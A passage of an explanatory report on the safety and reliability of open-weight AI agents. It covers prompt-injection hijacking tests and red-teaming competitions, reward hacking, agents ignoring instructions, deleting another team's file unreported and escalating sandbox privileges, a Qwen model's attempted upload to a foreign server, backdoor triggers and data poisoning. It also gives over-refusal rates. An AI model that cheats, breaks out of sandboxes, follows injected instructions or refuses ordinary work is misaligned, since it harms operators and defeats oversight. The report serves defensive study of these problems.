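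Agents can also become less safe without any change to their weights. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that giving agents harmless written procedures helped them with ordinary tasks but raised their rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests by an average of 10.3 percentage points. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), letting models use tools on harmful requests that included images raised the rate at which they failed to refuse from 40.7% to 47.7% for open-weight models and from 22.1% to 26.3% for closed ones.

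All of these losses were accidental, but anyone who holds the weights can also remove safeguards on purpose.

### Repairing the damage

Hahm and colleagues repaired their agents without retraining them. They first made the Llama web agent start every response with "I can't". The agent refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. So they had another model propose gentler openings, tested each on a few harmful and harmless tasks, and kept the best. The chosen openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 points on the web tasks and 44.6 on the programming tasks, and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by only 1.8 points.

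This repair works best when the operator can set the opening of the response, as a self-hosting operator can. For the closed models, the researchers had to add text to the end of the user's prompt instead. That helped Gemini a great deal, but the Llama web agent refused only 14.3% of harmful tasks with the added text, compared with 79.4% when they set the opening of the response.

With access to activations, a builder can also prevent some of the damage during training. Yang and colleagues found an activation pattern associated with harmful searches and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a query moved towards it. Within 200 training steps, the models' searches became as safe as the original models', with almost no loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computation. The researchers did not test the method against attackers who know about the penalty, or on tools other than search.

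Another approach is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. *SCOPE SFT 9B*, a version of Qwen3.5-9B that operates a desktop computer, learned from ordinary tasks, refusals, and cases where the agent carries on safely after meeting a risk. Its download page reports that it completes 49.72% of ordinary tasks on one benchmark and avoids 66.30% of attacks on another. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), the paper on this model, describes earlier work that trained agents to ask the user to confirm sensitive actions.

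Too much safety training can make an agent much worse at its tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) applied a published method called AgentAlign to Qwen3-4B, and the model's score on tasks that need several tool calls fell from 64% to 17%. The original AgentAlign evaluation showed little loss, but it used easier tasks.

Some repairs need no access to the weights. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks when they ran as plain agents. When the researchers added a step for considering safety and a tool for refusing, both models refused more than 90% of harmful tasks. They also refused 19% and 24% of the harmless tasks. At those rates, the joinery firm's agent would refuse about two of its ten daily invoices.

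If the joinery firm fine-tunes its agent, it should test the new version with its tools connected, on fraudulent requests as well as old invoices, and remove the adapter if the agent has become less careful. If the firm has nobody to run those tests, it would have better control over an unaltered model with strict payment rules in the harness.

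## How open-weight agents compare in capability and reliability

An operator who doesn't modify a model gets whatever skills and habits its developer trained into it. The most careful comparisons of open-weight and closed models test how well they carry out cyberattacks, partly because governments run the tests and partly because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

### The UK's cyber tests

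In July 2026, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a narrow skill such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI rates 18 of the tasks as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security training, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for an expert. Each model got five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

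GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would put it five to eight months behind.

The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 matched the average of Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

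AISI reported a release lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The two ends of the newer range are GLM-5.2's two results. V4-Pro's lag on the network must be more than seven months, because it did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at cyberattacks even when it was new.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

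| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

An operator could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5, although the real costs may differ because AISI did not run the open-weight models through their developers' own services. Cheap repeated runs are valuable when a program can test every result and discard the failures, as in much software work. They would not help the joinery firm, because it can't discard a payment once it has been made.

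### GLM-5.2 beyond cyberattacks

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers mathematics, science and software as well as cyberattacks. To combine the results, CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for school exams. It assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI found the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, then scaled them so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time.

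On this scale, GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The cyber result agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. CAISI had tested V4-Pro in April and put it about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These models may therefore lag least in cyber skill, even though it gets the most attention.

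The individual scores vary a great deal. The table gives percentages from CAISI, with margins of error of up to 4.5 points.

| Benchmark | What the model does | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answers multiple-choice science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | Solves olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
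| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes reported faults in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrites a whole program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive | Solves hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Builds attacks on a part of the Chrome browser | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on science questions but scores 19 points lower on PortBench. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't train a model on its tasks, even by accident.

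Open-weight agents compare more favourably on office work. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA v2, in which agents take up to 250 turns to produce professional work such as reports and spreadsheets, and other AI models judge the results. The company's *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 1,524 on a scale that sets human performance at 1,000. That was in line with GPT-5.5, which was only about two months older. But an AI judge comparing two finished reports may miss a wrong figure that a hidden test would catch, so this result is weaker evidence of reliable work than PortBench.

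### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Ergo

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best closed models. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. A separate CAISI assessment had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points means little.

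The gap was widest for the most serious result in ExploitBench, an attack that can run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 coding benchmarks*, a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio, lists the model's ExploitBench score as 54.4, more than twice that of GLM-5.2 and close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, a closed model from April. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.0 and 76.5. The post lists K3's score as 32.2, almost exactly what the two government institutes found, which makes the list more credible. But according to Z.ai's model card, the company tested each task in three revisions and counted everything the model achieved in any of them, which favours models that succeed only occasionally.

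Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines several cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models, matching the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If AISI's figures and Epoch's are comparable at all, the average lag did not shrink between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Open-weight developers made a large jump in the summer, but closed models had already made one in the spring.

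GLM-5.3 may have caught up with GPT-5.6 Sol in office work. MindStudio reports GDPval-AA v2 scores of 1,769 for GLM-5.3 and 1,730 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that scale works like chess ratings, judges would prefer GLM-5.3's work about 56% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* shows that the model scored 60 on the company's general index, up from 51 for GLM-5.2, while the cost per task rose from about $0.46 to $0.68. GLM-5.3 did not improve on everything, and Kimi K3 still beat it by 76.5 to 73.0 on Toolathlon Verified, a test of tool use.

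Benchmarks may overstate what these models can do in ordinary use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind the best closed models overall, and at least four. Mowshowitz pointed out that Moonshot reported all of its scores at maximum effort, a setting at which K3 typically uses far more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol in similar tests. An operator who wants quick or cheap answers would use a lower setting, which would make the answers worse.

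The government tests came too early to include Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka ranked below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why the lag is longer on long tasks

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step of the network attack right 99% of the time and another 97%. They would look almost the same on a one-step task, but the first would have about a 72% chance of getting all 32 steps right (0.99³²) and the second about 38% (0.97³²). This calculation exaggerates the effect, since a real agent can notice a mistake and try again. But noticing mistakes is also a skill, and short tasks test it less.

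The results for Kimi K3 fit this explanation. K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of its ten runs, so it evidently had every skill required, but in the other nine it failed to use them all in sequence. One closed model completed the attack in six of its ten runs, and another did so in seven.

GLM-5.2's results fit less well. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and then stalled around step 11, which looks more like a single obstacle than a gradual build-up of mistakes. AISI says the results can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and regards the network results as weaker evidence.

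Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.2 did best on bounded technical tasks, solving three that required it to change its approach after a first failure. Irregular's other tests involve multi-stage attacks and open-ended research on real targets.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. When every good model scores above 90%, as on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark can't show how far apart they are. On long tasks, token limits can exaggerate the gap. CAISI stopped each PortBench attempt after a set number of tokens and counted the model's own output most heavily, so a model that writes more reaches the limit sooner. Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.2 wrote 43,000 tokens per task on its index, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1.

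Training may also matter. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as a possible reason for K3's weakness at building attacks. It may be easier to copy the stronger model's good answers than its ability to recover when something unexpected happens, but nobody has shown that this explains K3's results.

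For the joinery firm, this means a benchmark of short questions is a poor guide to how often an agent will process a morning's invoices without a mistake.

### Testing whether an agent can be hijacked

An agent that is good at its task can still be hijacked into following an attacker's instructions. Modern hijacking tests build on AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich described in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Each scenario gives the agent a legitimate task and hides a malicious one in the material it must read. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. In a version for the joinery firm, the legitimate task would be to pay the timber merchant, and the malicious one would be to send the money to a criminal's account.

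CAISI's test, HijackEval, is private. The agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI took 31 attacks from public sources and used them for four malicious tasks in each of these three kinds of material. For each combination of task and material, it first found the attack that worked best against a particular model on practice scenarios, as a real criminal could, and then measured how often that attack succeeded on new ones.

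Testing with public attacks reveals only part of the danger, because developers can train their models to resist them. In early tests by CAISI and AISI, the best existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, but the best of the new attacks their staff wrote for that model succeeded 81% of the time. HijackEval therefore has a second part, in which an automated system writes an attack, tries it on the model and keeps looking for a stronger one. CAISI counts how many attempts it takes to find attacks that work.

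GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack. In the second part of the test, it withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested but fewer than the US closed models. This part used only one malicious task, hidden in one place, with five runs per model, so the ranking could change with another task.

The comparison also wasn't equal, because CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' filters switched on and the open-weight models without any. That is fair for a firm choosing between them, since a self-hosted model has no filters unless the firm adds its own. But the results can't separate the effects of training from those of the filters.

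GLM-5.2 still did much better than the open-weight models CAISI tested a year earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) announced an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the most secure of the three was 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions, such as to send phishing emails or give away passwords. The US models included the open-weight gpt-oss, so the evaluation mainly compared Chinese and US developers. GLM-5.2's later result shows that a Chinese open-weight model can resist attacks already in circulation.

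### A competition that broke every model

Human attackers find weaknesses that automated tests miss. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack 13 models that used office tools, wrote code or operated a computer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a joint paper by Gray Swan, CAISI, AISI and several AI companies, reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts. About 3% of them (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model.

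CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and that more capable models were not always safer. Some kinds of attack worked on models from several developers. Other attacks tended to transfer from resistant models to less resistant ones, but seldom in the other direction. Gray Swan and its partners published 95 attacks that had succeeded against the open-weight Qwen, and none worked on any closed model.

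A criminal can download an open-weight model and practise attacking it in private for as long as it takes. To practise on a closed model, the criminal has to send attacks to the provider, which may notice and close the account. A criminal who finds an attack that works on Qwen, for example, can use it against every firm that runs the same version, though probably not against firms that use Claude.

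In December 2026, the start-up published newer results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that open-weight models resisted hijacking much less well than closed ones. With 15 different attacks, the chance that at least one would succeed was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If every attack on a model is equally likely to work and each is independent of the rest, then

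chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

where p is the chance that a single attack works. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, p comes to about 7%. That might sound tolerable for one email, but a criminal can send fifteen.

In practice, repeated attempts are not independent. When CAISI repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each in its early tests, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had a 57% chance of working, independent of the others, almost every task would have succeeded at least once. The agent must therefore have resisted some tasks quite consistently. A firm should find out which ones, because an agent that sometimes sends a stranger the whole customer list is more worrying than one that sometimes sends a harmless email.

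One set of results doesn't fit the pattern of weaker open-weight models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)* lists how often attacks hidden in documents succeeded in May 2026. They succeeded 12% of the time against the open-weight Kimi K2.5, compared with 34% against the closed GPT-5.3-Codex and 30% against the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. None succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, while half succeeded against the open-weight GLM-5. With 50 cases, 6 attacks succeeded against Kimi K2.5 and 17 against GPT-5.3-Codex, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But a newer model from Kimi's developer, Moonshot, did badly on Gray Swan's test, so a developer's record may not carry over from one model or test to the next.

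### Agents that break the rules by themselves

Agents can also disregard their operators even when no one is attacking them. One common form is reward hacking, which *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes as finding an unintended and undesirable strategy that scores well, such as marking invoices as paid without paying them.

Irregular looked for this behaviour in GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular first measured the model's ability to carry out attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. It moved between machines, wrote its own tools and repaired them when they failed. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December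 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by spotting what has changed, without understanding why the new code is dangerous. The model used memorized code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. No rule forbade this, and closed models had done it too.

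In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Because checking only the answers would miss this, Irregular advises operators to monitor the model's reasoning and actions as well, and to test how well it follows restrictions before they give it more access. Z.ai also seems to have expected some cheating. According to its model card, Z.ai limited the agent in one test to a few websites needed to install basic tools, so that the agent could not look up answers.

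Gray Swan's tracker compares 20 models on this kind of behaviour. Each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each version five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Models | Weights | Share of runs with cheating |
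|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The true rate for Opus 5.5, for example, could be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It is developing more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst on hijacking, so that partnership has not obviously influenced the results.

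### Openness or training

Whether a model's weights are open does not easily explain how often it cheats. The two models that cheated most are closed, and the open-weight model that cheated least did so less often than at least one Gemini 4 model. Cheating rates among Google's closed models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between two closed models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

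Training is a better explanation. In a separate study of closed models, AISI used an automated monitor to look for actions that went outside a task's limits or broke its rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's conclusion that the specific training techniques, including those meant to align a model with its operators' wishes, substantially shape how much it cheats. According to a quotation on the website jc-aiwiki, Z.ai has also written that reinforcement learning on code is especially prone to reward hacking because the reward usually depends only on whether a test passes.

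Openness itself probably makes agents somewhat easier to hijack, because a self-hosted model lacks a provider's filters and attackers can practise on it unseen. But training must matter too, because open-weight models differ so much from each other. Their developers can also invest in preventing hijacking. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, is helping to pay for a three-week public contest to hijack agents in the software that customers use.

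None of these comparisons tests open-weight and closed models of similar ability from the same developer, without filters on either, which would be the cleanest way to separate the two explanations. Gray Swan's cheating test included only four open-weight models, and the companies that made them differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in many ways besides publishing weights.

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that a company that hosts an open-weight model for its own staff needs reasonable behaviour built into the model. The joinery firm could choose a model with a good record on both hijacking and cheating, but it would have to check the record again whenever it changed versions. It would also still need its telephone check on new accounts, because people hijacked even the most resistant models in the competition.

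## Whether running a model locally keeps an agent contained

In one of its tests, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own AI models to businesses and governments, found reason to doubt that self-hosting a model keeps a firm's data in the building. Many buyers conclude that it does because no model provider can read their invoices. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, this idea has guided companies and government contractors for nearly two years.

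### Cohere's test of a Qwen model

Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose weights Alibaba had published on 24 August. People had downloaded it more than three million times by late October, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). The task came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents the work of a security analyst. In this defensive task, the agent had to write a rule for detecting malware that an attacker downloads with curl, a common file-transfer program, and then runs.

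Qwen3.8 wrote in its reasoning that it would call no tools, then called several. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that the model first listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and read the settings for looking up internet addresses. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that the upload contained only that fixed string and none of the information the model had just gathered.

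The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection. Cohere warned that on a developer's laptop, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule.

Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. It calculated that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could still produce up to 100 such calls. The joinery firm's agent makes about 50 calls each working day, so at Cohere's maximum rate it would make one such call about every eight years. But the rate comes from Cohere's test tasks and could be very different for other work.

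To find out what had triggered the model's behavior, Cohere gave it the beginning of the model's own network command and had it complete the line hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model chose an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, though the sandbox contained none. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Because Cohere supplied the beginning of each command, these figures don't measure how often the model would start such a command itself.

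### Leftover training or a planted instruction

Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training. Most researchers who commented thought it was a leftover. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) explains that if Alibaba's training environments routinely saved files to the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether a future Cohere model that had picked up addresses from Cohere's training environment would deserve the same suspicion.

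Other critics thought the model was doing its assigned task. Someone who writes detection rules may first run a harmless version of the attack to see what it leaves in the logs. This explanation is weaker, because the rule was supposed to detect a file being downloaded and run, but the model attempted an upload.

Critics also objected to the evidence. Cohere published a single trace, which ends before the result of the call. Its script for reproducing the behaviour only has the model continue text from just before the web address, and doesn't run any commands. The 64 addresses the model produced this way included some at Amazon and Microsoft. Cohere published no comparable results for other models, including its own, so nobody can say whether Qwen is unusual. Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, sent a request to the Beijing address and received an error indicating that no such storage space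 existed, though it may have existed at the time of the test.

Cohere has a commercial interest in the matter. It competes with Alibaba, its post promotes its own models as the ones customers can audit, and the test came from a new security business it was building around an acquisition. Cohere also asked governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models on government computers. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang was more cautious about motive. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) quotes him as saying that Cohere's own models also get "really creative" about breaking out of their sandboxes. It also describes one early sceptic who found strong evidence in the published material that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

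Alibaba did not comment in the first day of coverage. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that the news broke outside the company's business hours, and KIberblick reported a day later that VentureBeat and The Register were still waiting for answers. Owen wrote in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (2026) on 15 November that any explanation was still a guess.

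InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a guide to restricting agents' network access, reports that people who run Qwen models at home had already noticed something similar. In August, one user described an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B, the model that the joinery firm might put on its office computer. The agent named the address of a documentation page but requested invented Alibaba storage addresses instead, 16 times in one session. Another user logged 367 such attempts by a compressed copy of Flash-Next. In a third case, an agent running on an unnamed model made 11 requests of this kind, one of which carried a fragment of the page it was working on. None of these users was repeating Cohere's test, and their agents were trying to fetch files, whereas Cohere's had tried to send one, but the fragment still left the user's machine.

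The invented addresses contain dates and request numbers, like entries in a server log, and the word "routify", which is also the name of an Alibaba system that passes requests to its models. InsiderLLM cautions that no public evidence ties the addresses to that system. Even so, the leftover explanation fits the evidence better than espionage does. A spy would have had little use for a test string and would probably have made sure the destination existed. But if the name of the missing storage space is free, a stranger might be able to register it and collect whatever other copies of the model send there.

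### What the weights can do and what the tools can do

In *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, Bartlett (2026) points out that a network connection opens only when the harness acts on the model's text, for example by running a command or loading a web page, so the weights did not contact Beijing by themselves. Using Flash-Next as a chatbot with no tools therefore avoids this kind of leak. An agent can reach whatever its tools can reach, even if the model runs locally.

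Loading a model can run code that comes with it. Some older file formats for weights can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, and some models come with extra code that the user has to approve. A newer format, safetensors, holds only the numbers and a description of them, so it avoids the first problem.

An operator can't be sure what a model intends, so the model's tools need limits that don't depend on its intentions. In the GLM-5.3 tests described in the previous section, Irregular advised operators to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its actions. The actions matter more, because in the Qwen case anyone who had read only the reasoning would have expected no tool calls. KIberblick recommends logging every tool call, including blocked ones, because Cohere discovered the upload only by seeing what its sandbox had stopped.

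### Three limits on the invoice agent

The joinery firm could start by blocking outgoing traffic by default. A firewall, or a go-between program called a proxy, refuses every connection except those on a short list. If the model runs on the same computer, the invoice agent needs to reach only its email provider, the bank and the accounts program. An upload to Beijing would fail, and the firm would find the attempt in its log.

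The second limit is narrow credentials, meaning passwords and keys that allow only what the task requires. The agent's email key could let it read messages but not send them, and its bank key could let it pay only suppliers the firm has already saved. The third limit is that the harness holds each payment until the owner approves it. If the payment is to a new account, the owner telephones the supplier before approving it.

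| What the agent does | Default block | Narrow credentials | Approval for payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads invoices to an unknown address | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Emails the customer list to a criminal | No effect, because the agent needs the email provider | Stop it if the key cannot send email | No effect |
| Pays £1,840 into a criminal's account | No effect, because the agent needs the bank | Stop it if the key covers only saved suppliers | Stops it if the owner telephones the merchant |
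| Pays the timber merchant twice | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the owner notices the repeat |
| Marks an invoice as paid without paying it | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Only the first row resembles what Cohere saw. The default block does little against a hijacked agent, because the criminal can usually get what they want through a service the agent is allowed to use. The last row would need a different check, such as comparing the accounts with the bank statement every week.

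Permitted connections can also leak data. If the accounts program keeps its files with a large cloud company and the firm permits that company's whole storage domain, the agent could upload invoices to another customer's space there. A firewall that blocks connections may still let the agent look up internet addresses. The agent could then put stolen text into the name it looks up, and the request would carry that text to an outside server. The proxy should therefore do the lookups itself, and only for names on the list.

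Agents that write software are harder to restrict because they often need to download packages, the ready-made components that programmers share. InsiderLLM cites a study of 16 code models in which, on average, at least 5.2% of the package names given by commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. A criminal can register one of those names and publish malicious code under it, which an agent can then download from an address that the firewall permits. A permitted route can also have flaws, like the one in the package installer that let OpenAI's models out of their sandbox in July.

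A sandbox also has to withstand the agent inside it. In a separate offline test, according to Constantin, Flash-Next tried to create a disk in the computer's memory, which requires administrator rights. When the sandbox blocked this, the model used a Linux feature to make itself administrator of a private area. That gives it access to more of the operating system, where there may be flaws to exploit, but not control of the whole machine. KIberblick advises operators to turn the feature off, block the address that hands out cloud access keys, and keep real credentials out of tests.

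Even a careful operator can get the settings wrong. Bartlett tried several ways of cutting off a test agent on his own computers, and two failed without warning. In the first, the settings meant to isolate the agent let it connect directly to the internet. In the second, a firewall rule blocked the agent but also disrupted every other user's connections for about six hours before he noticed. He recommends trying to make a connection from inside the sandbox before trusting it. The joinery firm, which has no technical staff, would need somebody to do this after every change to the harness.

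### Backdoors and where the weights came from

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a name or a phrase. Suppose a criminal has trained a model to accept new bank details without question whenever an email contains the words "per our spring schedule". The joinery firm tests the model on a thousand old invoices, none of which contains the phrase. The model passes, and it works properly until the criminal sends the firm an email containing those words.

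Zhang told TechCrunch that companies should treat an open model like any other program they download from the internet. That is good advice about permissions, but a model is harder to inspect than most programs. An expert can read a program's instructions and look for one that sends files elsewhere, whereas a backdoor in a model is spread across many unlabelled numbers that also affect the model's other behavior.

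Testing can also miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears at random in one call in 100,000, a test of 10,000 calls has about a 10% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance requires about 300,000 calls. A backdoor is harder to find, because it may never appear without its trigger, however many calls the tester makes. Guessing the trigger without a clue is impractical, since a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has 22.5 billion possible triggers of just two tokens. Activation probes may help, but an operator normally needs examples of the behaviour to build one. Inspection can therefore find a backdoor if the inspector is lucky or has a good lead, but a clean result doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

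People other than the developer could also plant a backdoor. An outsider could place poisoned text where the developer will collect it for training. In earlier research, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data. Someone could also tamper with a copy after the release. Bot Mutiny, citing Hugging Face, reports more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and many people who run models at home use a version that a stranger has compressed.

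A digital fingerprint, or checksum, can confirm that a downloaded file is identical to the one the developer published, but not that the developer's file is safe. It is also no use for checking a stranger's compressed copy, because compression changes nearly every weight, with or without a backdoor. The joinery firm would do better to use a compressed version from the developer, or to have someone it trusts compress the original.

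### Poisoned data that looks harmless by itself

If the joinery firm fine-tunes its model, it also has to trust the training data. It would be sensible to train a test model on any outside data first and see whether it misbehaves, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this test can miss a backdoor that appears once clean data is mixed in.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was told to answer only in German and continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 replies kept for training consisted only of numbers, so they contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists never answered in German. After 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users were added to the training data, the newly trained model gave 72% of its answers in German when a question mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't.

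The extra training did not cause the German answers. When the researchers trained the model for just as long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, without the name, it answered only in English.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can attribute the German habit to either one, and it mostly picks the task. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the habit stays hidden. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves only the name to account for the difference. Their simple model of this process is

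strength of the backdoor = 1 ÷ (1 + c ÷ P + c ÷ (a + q × C))

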